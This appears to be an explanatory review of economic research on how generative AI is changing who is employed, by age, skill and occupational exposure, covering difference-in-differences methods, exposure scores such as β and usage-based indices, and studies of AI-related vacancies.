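# How generative AI is changing who is employed: evidence by age, skill and exposure

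## What does it mean for AI to change the mix of jobs and not their number?

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material on request. It came into wide use after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and economists have since been searching employment records for its effects. Some look for changes in the level of employment (the total number of people in work), and others in its composition (how that total divides between groups such as young and old, or junior and senior). Most find little change in the level, while several find large changes in the composition.

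Total employment in the United States has hardly changed. *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports 163.6 million people in work in November 2026, about 0.1% fewer than a year earlier. Unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0% over the same year, but only because the labour force (everyone who works or is looking for work) shrank by about a million. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, updated August 2026) follows several million employees through records from the payroll company ADP. Total employment in its sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, but employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen 19% behind that of young workers in less exposed ones. Exposure is an estimate of how far AI could do, or already does, an occupation's tasks.

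Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. This can be consistent with the payroll finding, because a graduate who fails to get a job exposed to AI and takes another kind still counts as employed.

In an invented economy of 100 jobs, young workers in exposed occupations hold 10, older workers in exposed occupations hold 40, and workers in unexposed occupations hold 50. A few years later the counts are 8, 41 and 51. The total is still 100, but the young exposed group has shrunk by 20%, while the older exposed group has grown by 2.5% and the unexposed group by 2%. Without the split by age, the data would show only a fall in exposed jobs from 50 to 49, which could be mistaken for noise. Similarly, workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a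 tenth of the real ADP sample, so even a steep fall in their employment barely changes the total.

The example counts jobs, so it doesn't show what happened to individual workers. The same counts could arise without anyone losing a job, if the young workers in the earlier count aged into the older group and employers then hired eight beginners where they used to hire ten.

### Why a technology can help one group and hurt another

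Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a range of tasks, each of which can be done by workers or machines. Automation moves some tasks from workers to machines, and they call the resulting loss of work the displacement effect. But firms automate to save money, and the savings raise output, which increases the demand for people in the tasks that machines have not taken over. They call this the productivity effect. New technology may also create new tasks that people do better than machines, as computers did with software development and database design. This is the reinstatement effect.

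An industry's total pay equals the value it adds multiplied by the share of that value that goes to workers. Automation raises the value and lowers the share, so total pay can rise or fall. Workers fare worst with what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which replace people but save little money. A machine that is very good at its task also replaces people, but it saves much more money, which increases demand for related goods and work.

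When AI reduces the work needed to make a product, the effect on jobs depends on how much more customers buy as the price falls. Imagine a product that takes one hour of work per unit and sells 100 units. AI cuts the work to 48 minutes per unit, and the price falls by a fifth. If customers now buy 110 units, the total work falls from 100 hours to 88, and jobs are lost. If they buy 125, it stays at 100 hours. If they buy 140, it rises to 112 hours, and the industry hires. Economists call this response to price the elasticity of demand, and it can change over an industry's life. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, followed the US textile, steel and car industries over two centuries and found that automation at first increased employment, because demand was highly elastic. Once customers had most of what they wanted, further automation reduced employment.

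Work may also turn up in a different industry. When horse-powered reapers and harvesters spread across American farms between 1850 and 1870, the share of agricultural income that went to workers fell from 33% to 17%. Employment shifted to manufacturing, which relied more on labour and was creating new kinds of job, and demand for labour in the economy as a whole rose. There is no law that new tasks must keep up with lost ones, however. By Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates, displacement and reinstatement almost exactly cancelled out in the United States between 1947 and 1987, at just under 0.5% of labour demand a year each. From 1987 to 2017 displacement ran at 0.7% a year and reinstatement at 0.35%. (They measure labour demand by total pay, so the figures combine wages with numbers of jobs.)

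Each of these effects can fall unevenly across workers. Suppose the young staff of a law firm mostly draft routine documents and the older staff mostly deal with clients. A tool that does the drafting takes over tasks from the young staff. It also allows the firm to charge lower fees, which bring in more clients, who need the older staff. The firm then employs fewer young staff and more older staff, and its total headcount may not change. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) build a formal model of this kind for junior and senior workers in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*.

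Some studies of firms that use AI appear to show the mix of jobs changing without a change in their number. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, found that large firms that took up AI in 2023 shifted employment from exposed to unexposed occupations while their total staff stayed on its earlier trend. Total staff at smaller adopters fell below trend, but these firms employ too few people to move national employment. *Generative AI*, a Banque de France article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues from October 2026, reports that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in exposed occupations, although firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total employment.

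### How economists compare groups

Employment changes for many reasons at once, so researchers can't read the effect of AI directly from a count of jobs. They usually use difference-in-differences, which takes the change over time in a more affected group and subtracts the change in a less affected one. This method assumes that employment in the two groups would have changed in parallel without AI. In the invented figures below, AI tools arrive just after the 2022 count.

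| Year | Exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| 2021 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| 2022 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2023 | 97 | 102 | −5 |
| 2024 | 94 | 104 | −10 |

Between 2022 and 2024, exposed jobs fell by 6 and less exposed jobs rose by 4, so the difference-in-differences is −6 − 4 = −10. An event study does the same subtraction for every year, measuring each change from a base year. The last column of the table uses 2022 as the base and shows when the gap opened.

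The argument depends heavily on the zeros for 2020 and 2021. If exposed jobs had stood at 104 in 2020 and 102 in 2021, the gap would run 8, 4, 0, −5, −10. Exposed jobs would have been falling behind by four points a year before the tools existed, and that trend alone would have brought the gap to −8 by 2024. AI could then explain at most 2 of the 10 points. Economists call this earlier difference in trends a pre-trend, and it is the most common reason to distrust a result of this type.

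Researchers usually do these subtractions in a regression with fixed effects, which control for everything that observations from the same unit or period share. A fixed effect for each group removes lasting differences in size, and one for each month removes anything that affects all groups alike, such as a recession. In some estimates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also include a separate effect for every firm in every month. If a firm freezes all hiring in March 2023, the freeze affects its exposed and less exposed jobs alike, so it drops out of the comparison. The comparison still includes anything that affects exposed occupations but not others in the same firm, whether or not it has to do with AI.

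A triple difference also subtracts the gap among older workers from the gap among young workers. If employment in exposed jobs falls 10 points behind employment in less exposed jobs among the young, and 3 points behind among older workers, the triple difference is −7 points. A shock that hurt exposed occupations equally at every age can't have produced that result.

These designs are awkward to apply to AI because ChatGPT, unlike a drug in a trial, became available to almost everyone at once. Occupations differ only in how much they could use it. Xu, Zhao and Ding (2024) examine what a difference-in-differences measures when an event reaches every unit. They distinguish finding that one group responded differently from claiming that the trait used to sort the groups caused the difference. Exposed occupations also tend to be well-paid office work, so other features of that work may explain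 what happened to them.

All these methods give relative figures, which alone don't show whether exposed jobs were lost. If both groups start at 100 and exposed jobs end up 20% behind, they may have fallen to 80 while the others stayed at 100, or stayed at 100 while the others grew to 125. The gap for young workers in the ADP records combines an 11% fall in the more exposed occupations with a 10% rise in the less exposed ones.

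A group's share of employment can also fall while the group hardly shrinks. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, studied foreign affiliates of companies that adopted AI, using data from 41 countries. They found that the junior share of the workforce declined, mainly because senior employment grew and to a lesser extent because junior employment fell. Similarly, falling below a trend doesn't necessarily mean cutting staff. Bonin and colleagues place Danish adopters about 11% below their earlier path by late 2025, relative to non-adopters. The typical adopter could be that far below its path if it had been on course to grow by 15% but grew by only 2%.

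### The missing intercept

A comparison between groups leaves out whatever moved all of them together. Economists call this the missing intercept problem, because the comparison gives the slope of the line that relates exposure to employment and not its height. *From Cross-section to Aggregates*, a set of lecture slides by the economist Benjamin Moll, puts it in one equation, which for jobs would read:

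*y* = α + β*x* + γ*X*

Here *y* is employment in one group, *x* is that group's own exposure and *X* is average exposure in the economy. β is the effect of a group's own exposure, and γ is the effect of average exposure on every group. If average exposure rises by one unit, total employment changes by β + γ. But *X* is the same for all groups on a given date, so a date fixed effect absorbs γ*X* and the regression estimates only β.

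Suppose half of all jobs are exposed to AI, and employment growth in that half ends up 10 percentage points behind growth in the rest. If exposed jobs fell by 10% and the rest did not change, total employment is down 5%. If exposed jobs fell by 5% and the rest grew by 5% because displaced workers found jobs there, total employment is unchanged. If exposed jobs fell by 13% and the rest fell by 3% because people who had lost well-paid jobs spent less in shops and restaurants, total employment is down 8%. A difference-in-differences estimate is −10 percentage points in all three cases.

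Economists had this problem when they studied imports from China. *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (Albrecht, 2025) describes how David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared US regions and scaled up the regional gap to a benchmark national loss of roughly 1.5 million manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007. Later researchers used models of the whole economy to estimate the effects that the regional comparison missed. One team estimated a loss of 2.2 million jobs and another a gain of about 1.5 million, and the regional comparison can't show which is right.

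Albrecht adds that a firm using AI to cut its prices may grow by taking customers from its rivals, but this source of growth disappears once the rivals have the same tools. Even a perfect comparison of early adopters with non-adopters is therefore a poor guide to what happens when all firms adopt. Hosseini and Lichtinger include the missing-intercept warning with their own results on AI. Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025), in *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, propose a statistical method for estimating the common part of an effect together with the relative part, though Moll guesses that no general solution exists and that each application will need its own model.

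A flat national total doesn't show that AI has left the number of jobs unchanged, because total employment might have grown without AI. This is less of a problem for studying the mix of jobs, because an effect that raises or lowers employment in every group by the same percentage doesn't change their shares. Comparisons between groups are therefore much better suited to finding out whose share of employment is falling than to finding out how many jobs there will be.

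### What else happened around 2022

Whether AI caused a shift in composition depends partly on timing, and several events happened close together. GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers, had been available in a limited preview since June 2021, so some workplaces had generative AI well before ChatGPT. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Some firms had also hired more people during the pandemic than they turned out to need. In *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal point out that AI models could do very little in 2022. They think other causes may well explain the first drop in the hiring of young workers, and that AI is a more plausible cause from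 2024, when the models were better and more firms used them. An event study that measures changes from November 2022 will also pick up the effects of the rate rises and the end of the hiring boom if these hit exposed occupations harder than others.

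## How is a job's exposure to AI measured?

Anyone who compares exposed jobs with less exposed ones needs an exposure score for each occupation. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the one that most studies use, and the journal *Science* published it in 2024. They started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about a thousand occupations as lists of tasks, 19,265 in all. Raters then judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. They sorted the tasks into three classes:

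- **No exposure (E0):** the model saves less than half the time, or the quality suffers.
- **Direct exposure (E1):** a chatbot alone could halve the time.
- **Exposure with added software (E2):** a chatbot alone could not halve the time, but software built on top of the model could.

An occupation's score, β, is the share of its tasks in E1 plus half the share in E2. Suppose an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, of which three are directly exposed (E1), four need added software (E2) and three are not exposed. Its score is β = (3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0) / 10 = 0.5. Eloundou and colleagues also report α, which counts only direct exposure and would be 0.3 here, and ζ, which counts both classes fully and would be 0.7. Their actual scores give double weight to tasks O\*NET marks as core. Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, in *Across the Atlantic*, weighted tasks by the share of the working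 day they take up and got almost the same scores (a correlation of 0.971 with β, where 1 is perfect agreement).

An occupation scores a β of 0.5 if all ten of its tasks need added software, or if five are directly exposed and five are unexposed, so the score doesn't mean that AI can do half the job. Tasks that need added software get half weight to allow for the investment the software requires. But Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) point out in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that no data can settle what the weight should be. They built a new index with seven more recent models and adjusted it to actual AI use. With the half weight, fewer workers count as exposed on their index than on the 2023 scores, but more do if only direct exposure is counted.

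People familiar with language models produced one set of ratings, and OpenAI's GPT-4 produced another. The average β across occupations is 0.30 in the human ratings and 0.34 in the GPT-4 ratings, but people and GPT-4 gave the same rating to only about 66% of items. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the GPT-4 ratings in their payroll study.

*How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) measures exposure using abilities instead of tasks. O\*NET also records how much each occupation relies on 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. Online crowd workers rated how closely each ability relates to ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation and language modelling. An occupation's score is the average exposure of its abilities, weighted by their importance and prevalence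 in the job. To measure exposure to ChatGPT, Felten and colleagues counted only language modelling, which hardly changed the scores (a correlation of 0.979 with those based on all ten applications). Telemarketers scored highest, followed by university teachers of English, foreign languages and history. The method doesn't assess whether AI can do particular tasks, so a job that depends on language can score highly even if a chatbot would save the worker little time.

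### Scores based on real use

AI companies can see what people ask their products to do, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an Economic Index based on these records. In the first release, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) used Claude to match a million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 to the closest O\*NET tasks. About 36% of occupations had some Claude use in at least a quarter of their tasks, but only 4% had it in at least three-quarters. For physical therapists, the share was 25%. People used Claude for tasks like research and patient education, but not for hands-on treatment.

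The index also splits conversations by type of use. In automation use, someone hands over a whole task or keeps pasting error messages back until the code works. In complementary use, someone improves a draft together with the model, asks it to explain a subject or has it check finished work. Handa and colleagues classified 43% of conversations as automation and 57% as complementary, which they call "augmentative". The complementary share may be higher, because they couldn't see whether users edited the output after leaving the chat. They also couldn't see who was asking, so a question about nutrition counts towards a dietitian's tasks even if it comes from someone planning their own meals.

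In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 200,000 US conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. They separate the user's goal from the AI's action. If someone asks why a printer keeps jamming, the goal is to repair equipment and the action is to explain a technical matter. They ignore any work activity that makes up less than 0.05% of use. For the rest, they multiply three numbers: the activity's weight in the occupation, the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the task, and the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. If the weight is 0.4 and the two shares are 80% and 50%, the activity adds 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.16 to the occupation's score. The final score averages the results for goals and actions. It correlates at 0.73 with the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics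 now uses it in its exposure categories.

Scores of this type depend on who uses the product. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business use. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment but 0.7% of conversations. Low use of Claude in an occupation may mean that AI doesn't help with the work, or that workers use another product or haven't tried AI yet.

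In 2026 Massenkoff and McCrory built a measure for Anthropic that combines β with data on Claude use. Mouchel and colleagues explain that it gives more weight to automation than to complementary use, and that it counts a task only if the task appears at least 100 times in the usage data and has a β of at least 0.5. A task that GPT-4 rated as unexposed in 2023 therefore scores zero, however often people now use Claude for it.

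### From occupations to industries and states

Some employment records give a worker's industry and state but not their occupation. For these records, researchers average the exposure scores of the occupations in each state-industry cell (all the jobs in one industry in one state), weighting each score by the occupation's share of the cell's jobs. If 20% of a cell's jobs are in an occupation that scores 0.6 and 80% are in one that scores 0.1, the cell's exposure is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2.

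The job shares should come from a year before the AI tools arrived. Otherwise a cell that lost many of its exposed jobs would look less exposed. Averaging also hides differences between jobs, because a cell where every job scores 0.2 gets the same value as the one in the example. If employment in the example cell falls, the score can't show whether the lost jobs were among the exposed fifth.

The same problem arises with broad occupational groups. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance records that list only 22 of these groups. It averages exposure across the detailed occupations in each group, giving every occupation equal weight however many people work in it. The averages run from 0.069 for construction to 0.741 for computer and mathematical work.

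### Exposure and adoption

A company that bans chatbots may employ many people in exposed occupations without using AI. To find out where AI is actually used, economists therefore measure adoption, usually in one of four ways.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related vacancies | Job advertisements that ask for AI skills | Firms that train existing staff or buy ready-made tools |
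| Surveys of workers | Whether people report using AI at work | Most detail by occupation and task, because samples are small |
| Surveys of firms | Whether managers report that the firm uses AI | Use that managers don't know about |
| Firms' spending on AI | Payments for AI subscriptions and services | Free tools, accounts that staff pay for, AI included in other software |

Only a survey of workers can detect someone who uses a free chatbot without telling their employer, and some workers may not admit it even in a survey. Job advertisements are also an imperfect record of hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that generative AI may lead employers to post more of them with less intention of filling the jobs.

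Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, give a reason to prefer exposure even where adoption data exist: adoption depends on workers' attitudes, company policy and the state of the labour market. A firm may buy AI tools because it is growing fast or because it needs to cut costs, and either would affect its hiring even without the tools. Exposure depends on task descriptions and on what AI can do, which individual employers don't control.

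Exposure scores predict use fairly well. Dominski and colleagues compared them with four waves of a US survey, from August 2025 to May 2026, for the 141 occupations with enough respondents. On average, 45% of workers in these occupations used generative AI at work, with a range from 5% to 87%. The correlation with use was 0.73 for ζ and 0.70 for the language-modelling score of Felten and colleagues, so each accounts for about half of the variation in use between occupations. The study doesn't give a figure for β. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), which uses exposure ratings by nine language models, found that the share of workers who reported using AI software rose from 18% in late 2023 to 25% in the first half of 2024, with the increase confined to the more exposed jobs.

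### Weaknesses of the scores

Most studies use exposure scores from early 2023, and AI has improved much since then. Dominski and colleagues had three language models rate how exposed the same tasks were to AI at four stages of its development. On a scale of 0 to 100, average exposure was 12 for the machine learning that came before ChatGPT, 27 for early chatbots, 36 for reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) and 45 for agents (which carry out long tasks on their own).

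A rise in every occupation's score matters less if the order stays the same, because many studies only sort occupations into quintiles, five groups from least to most exposed. But scores also depend on the rater. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the 2023 instructions to three newer models. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement was as low as 57%.

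Different scores may also agree mainly because they both separate physical work from desk work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) presents a new score whose correlation with β is about 0.92 across all tasks, but only about 0.4 once physical tasks are screened out. The two scores therefore agree much less about which desk work is exposed.

Exposure is also concentrated in educated office work. Dominski and colleagues sorted occupations by how much their exposure had risen since before generative AI. In the bottom quarter, 11% of workers have a bachelor's degree and average pay is about $21 an hour, compared with 63% and $46 in the top quarter. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that β and the original index by Felten and colleagues largely measure how much thinking a job involves. If so, the effects of a fall in technology hiring or the spread of remote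 work are easy to mistake for effects of AI. The Copilot score is less correlated with pay (0.13), partly because sales and office support jobs rank near the top.

None of these scores measures whether AI helps workers or replaces them. Felten and colleagues give the example of telemarketers, whom a language model could help by suggesting replies during a call or replace by making the call itself. Tomlinson and colleagues warn against assuming that a job will disappear because AI performs many of its activities. Cash machines took over a core task of bank tellers, but the number of tellers rose as banks opened more branches.

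Separating automation from complementary use comes closer to measuring whether AI replaces workers, but it classifies conversations rather than jobs. A programmer who hands all debugging to Claude may keep the job and write more software. If a firm replaces a copywriter with AI, the copywriter's conversations drop out of the data. Yin and Ogut conclude that usage records are better at showing how AI helps the people who use it than whom it replaces.

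### How well the scores predict outcomes

*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 comparison of such scores by Morgan Frank, Yong-Yeol Ahn and Esteban Moro. No single score predicted an occupation's risk of unemployment well, but a weighted combination of five explained 29.8% of the variation. The scores were weakly and sometimes negatively correlated with each other. Most of them predate ChatGPT and rate earlier technologies, which makes the weak correlations less surprising.

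Massenkoff and McCrory found that their combined measure predicts the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of job growth, while β alone does not. But these are forecasts, not actual changes in employment. Yin and Ogut found that the link depends heavily on who uses Claude, since it shrank by 45% when they reweighted the conversations to match the US workforce.

They then tested the same type of measure on actual employment from 2015 to 2024. They built ten versions from different sets of Claude and Copilot conversations and kept everything else the same. The size of the estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9, and switching from consumer to business use of Claude reversed its sign. Reweighting to match the workforce cut the Claude estimate by 93%, so it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The Copilot estimate fell by 42% but remained significant. Scores from AI raters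 have a similar problem. In the study by Yin, Vu and Persico, the size of the estimated effect on individuals varied by a factor of 2.4 depending on which model rated the tasks.

Some economists therefore repeat their analysis with several scores. *AI and Jobs* (2025), by the US think tank EIG, uses five measures from four papers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap among young workers persists under alternative measures. Using several scores makes a result less dependent on the quirks of any one of them. It does much less to rule out another cause that affects office work in general, because nearly all the scores rank office work above physical work.

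## What do employers' AI-related vacancies show?

An employer that advertises for machine-learning engineers is probably adopting AI. Economists used such AI-related vacancies to study jobs well before ChatGPT, when a firm that wanted AI usually had to hire specialists to build it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2022), Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues analysed almost all the vacancies posted online in the United States from 2010 to 2018, collected by the company Burning Glass. The AI of that decade recognised images, translated text and made predictions from data, so their results are only indirect evidence about generative AI.

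### Exposed workplaces in the 2010s

Acemoglu and colleagues treated all of a firm's vacancies in one local labour market as coming from a single establishment. They left out industries that mostly sell AI to others, such as information and business services. They scored each establishment by the average AI exposure of the occupations it advertised for in 2010–12, so its later hiring couldn't affect the score. They repeated the analysis with three sets of occupational scores: an earlier version of the ability-based index by Felten and colleagues, an index by Michael Webb that matches job descriptions to AI patents, and a rating of how suitable tasks are for machine learning.

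With the Felten scores, AI vacancies grew about 16% more at establishments that were one standard deviation more exposed, which is roughly the difference between finance and mining. Non-AI vacancies grew 13.8% less at the more exposed establishments, with a standard error of 4.2 points. (An estimate usually counts as statistically significant if it is at least twice its standard error.) This gap in non-AI vacancy growth was 11.9% after controls for industry, firm size and location, and 4.8% between establishments of the same firm. It was 1.9% from 2010 to 2014, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 11.9% from 2014 to 2018, when AI vacancies took off.

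The other two scores support this finding less well. Webb's index initially gives a larger gap (17.2%), but the gap shrinks to 2.2% when establishments are compared within the same firm, and it changes sign with further controls. The machine-learning rating shows no consistent fall in hiring, though it also hardly predicts which establishments advertised for AI specialists. When Acemoglu and colleagues converted vacancies into employment, they estimated 7.2% fewer non-AI workers by 2018 for each standard deviation of exposure. The standard error is 4.7 points, so this estimate is much less certain than the fall in vacancies.

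Their model shows when AI should reduce employment at an exposed establishment:

change in employment = [−1 + (ερ − 1)π] × exposure

Exposure is the share of the establishment's work that AI can take over, and π is the proportion by which AI cuts the cost of that work. The elasticity of demand for the product is ε, and ρ is how much lower costs reduce prices. The −1 is the displacement effect and the rest is the productivity effect. Suppose exposure is 10%, ε is 3 and the firm passes on all its savings (ρ = 1). If AI makes the work 20% cheaper, employment falls by 6%. At 50%, employment doesn't change, and with larger savings it rises. Acemoglu and colleagues infer from the fall in hiring that the AI of the 2010s mostly replaced workers and saved firms little.

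Exposed establishments also changed the skills they asked for. For non-AI jobs, Acemoglu and colleagues tracked how often each skill appeared per vacancy and added up the falls and the rises separately. If bookkeeping fell from 60% of an establishment's advertisements to 20%, it would add 0.4 to the falls. The average establishment had falls of 4.7 and rises of 6.3. An extra standard deviation of exposure added 0.83 to the falls and 0.95 to the rises, mostly in a few areas such as finance, marketing, engineering and information technology. When establishments were compared within the same firm, the more exposed ones still dropped more skills but did not add more new ones, perhaps because new skills appear throughout a firm or at its headquarters.

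Acemoglu and colleagues found no effect on employment in industries or occupations as a whole. For each standard deviation of AI exposure, industry employment grew 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly between 2010 and 2016, and occupational employment grew 0.51 points a year faster between 2010 and 2018, but neither difference is statistically significant. They also report no effect on pay, although in their estimates using the Felten scores, wages in exposed occupations grew 0.17 points a year more slowly, a difference almost three times its standard error.

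They think AI was still too rare to affect the totals. Their within-firm estimates imply that a 10% increase in AI vacancies goes with about 3% less other hiring. AI vacancies in finance rose almost ninefold, but exposure explained only 1.6% of the variation between establishments in the growth of AI vacancies. These figures imply that the AI adoption explained by exposure reduced other hiring in finance by only about 1% over the whole period. The industry data also end in 2016, soon after the surge in AI vacancies began. And if exposed establishments lost business to others in the same industry, their hiring would fall without any change in the industry's total.

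### Why firms that invested in AI still grew

In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) measured AI investment by using résumés and vacancies to count AI specialists at listed US companies. Companies whose share of AI specialists rose by one standard deviation more between 2010 and 2018 had 18.1% more growth in employment and 19.5% more in sales. The extra growth began two to three years after the investment, and there was no sign of it beforehand.

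Companies may invest more in AI because they are already thriving, so Babina and colleagues also looked at where companies had recruited before 2010. Those that had recruited from universities strong in AI research could later hire AI specialists more easily, for reasons that had little to do with their own prospects. The extra AI investment that these ties predict was also associated with faster growth. Sales per worker didn't rise, which suggests that the companies were not mainly using AI to save labour. They registered more trademarks and product patents, and growth was strongest at companies that were already large.

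Firms that invested in AI changed the makeup of their workforces as they grew. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2022) found that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment reduced the share of staff without a college education by 7.2 percentage points. The share whose highest qualification was an associate or bachelor's degree rose by 3.7 points, the share with a master's by 2.9 and the share with a doctorate by 0.6. The share with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) also rose. The share of junior staff rose by 1.6 points, while the shares in middle and senior management fell.

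In the companies Chandar and Klein Teeselink studied, the junior share fell. But Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, found that the firms that spent most on generative AI increased employment by about 10% and entry-level staff by 12%, while firms that spent little saw no significant change in employment.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) estimated both the loss of work to AI and the growth of the firms that use it. Their measure of AI adoption ends in 2023, so it largely predates generative AI. They searched LinkedIn profiles for people who build AI for listed companies, and used a language model to extract more than a million uses of AI from their job descriptions. They compared the wording of each use with the tasks in O\*NET. At JPMorgan Chase, AI for forecasting and fraud detection closely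 matched the tasks of accountants and financial specialists. At Walmart, AI for pricing and supply chains matched the tasks of purchasing managers and buyers.

When a task became one standard deviation more exposed to a company's AI, the company asked for the related skills 2% less in its vacancies. The effect on a whole occupation depends on how many of its tasks are exposed. A customer service chatbot can do most of an agent's work, whereas software that files expense reports leaves an employee more time for other tasks. An occupation's share of a company's staff fell by about 14.5% over five years for each additional standard deviation of average exposure. It rose by 7.5% for each additional standard deviation in how concentrated the exposure was in a few tasks.

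Well-paid occupations with high exposure lost about 3.1% of their employment relative to the least exposed occupations in the same company. But these occupations were more common at companies that adopted AI, and those companies grew faster, so the occupations' share of total employment rose slightly. Business, financial and engineering occupations still lost almost 2% of their employment share over five years. Food preparation also lost share, although AI did little of its work, because restaurants and similar employers rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly.

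All three results can be true at once. Suppose a company has 100 staff, 20 of them in an exposed occupation. AI reduces the occupation's share of staff from 20% to 17%, but the company grows to 118 people, so it still employs about 20 people in that occupation (17% of 118). A study of tasks would find that AI replaces labour, a study of companies would find growth, and a count of jobs in the occupation would find no change.

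Acemoglu and colleagues compare establishments by how much of their work AI could do, while Babina and colleagues compare companies by how much AI they built, including AI for new products. In the data of Acemoglu and colleagues, establishments that posted more AI vacancies also hired more for other jobs. The negative effect on other hiring appears only for the part of AI adoption that follows from an establishment's mix of tasks.

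Some of the growth at AI companies may have come at the expense of their rivals. Babina and colleagues found that industries with more AI investment also grew, but they counted only listed companies. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2024) covers employers of every kind, comparing 722 local labour markets across the United States between 2000 and 2020. It measures AI by the growth of occupations whose vacancies often ask for machine-learning and data-analysis software. Total employment fell in areas with more AI relative to areas with less. Low-skilled and production workers lost most, while the best-paid tenth and people in STEM occupations gained. This conflicts with Acemoglu and colleagues, who found no effect on whole industries, though the two studies cover different periods and measure AI differently.

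### Film, publishing and broadcasting after 2022

Palmedo, Lutes and Safner (2026), of the US Copyright Office, extended this approach into the period of generative AI in *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries*. They studied film and sound recording, publishing (including software), and broadcasting. Average employment in these industries fell by 6.0% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, while it rose by 3.9% in all other industries. The film and television strikes of 2023 don't seem to explain the gap, which hardly changed when the researchers excluded New York and California for the two quarters most affected.

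To see which workers gained or lost, they took employment from the Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which cover payroll jobs but not freelancers. They joined these records to a University of Maryland count of AI vacancies for each metropolitan area and quarter from 2018 to 2024. Their general model is:

ln(*Emp*) = α + β₁ ln(*AI*) + β₂*C* + β₃(ln(*AI*) × *C* × *After*) + β₄*X* + *FE* + ε

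*Emp* is the number of people employed for the whole quarter, *AI* is the number of AI vacancies, and *C* is the workers' education, sex or age group. *After* equals 1 from the start of 2023 and 0 before. *X* stands for controls such as earnings and total local employment, and *FE* stands for area, industry and quarter fixed effects. Palmedo and colleagues used the regressions to calculate how many more or fewer jobs each group has when AI vacancies rise from two to three. The table gives these figures for the periods before and after the end of 2022.

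| Group | All three industries | Film and sound | Publishing | Broadcasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | −0.5 → −0.1 | −1.8 → −2.3 | 0.8 → 1.9 | 0.2 → 0.0 |
| High school | −1.0 → −0.6 | −1.0 → −1.7 | −0.9 → 0.7 | −1.2 → −1.3 |
| Some college | −0.1 → 0.1 | 0.2 → −0.7 | 0.2 → 1.4 | −0.7 → −1.0 |
| Bachelor's or higher | 3.6 → 3.3 | 3.2 → 2.2 | 4.8 → 5.0 | 3.0 → 2.3 |
| Men | 1.3 → 1.1 | 1.3 → −0.2 | 2.4 → 3.2 | 0.3 → −0.2 |
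| Women | −0.1 → 0.0 | −0.3 → −1.1 | −0.2 → 1.0 | 0.4 → 0.1 |
| Aged 22–24 | −3.7 → −4.6 | −5.7 → −6.0 | −0.1 → −1.2 | −3.9 → −5.2 |
| Aged 25–34 | 2.9 → 2.5 | 0.4 → −0.4 | 4.6 → 4.3 | 3.0 → 2.7 |
| Aged 35–44 | 2.9 → 2.8 | 2.2 → 1.1 | 2.9 → 3.6 | 3.1 → 2.8 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.3 → 1.6 | 2.4 → 1.7 | 0.9 → 2.1 | 0.9 → 0.7 |
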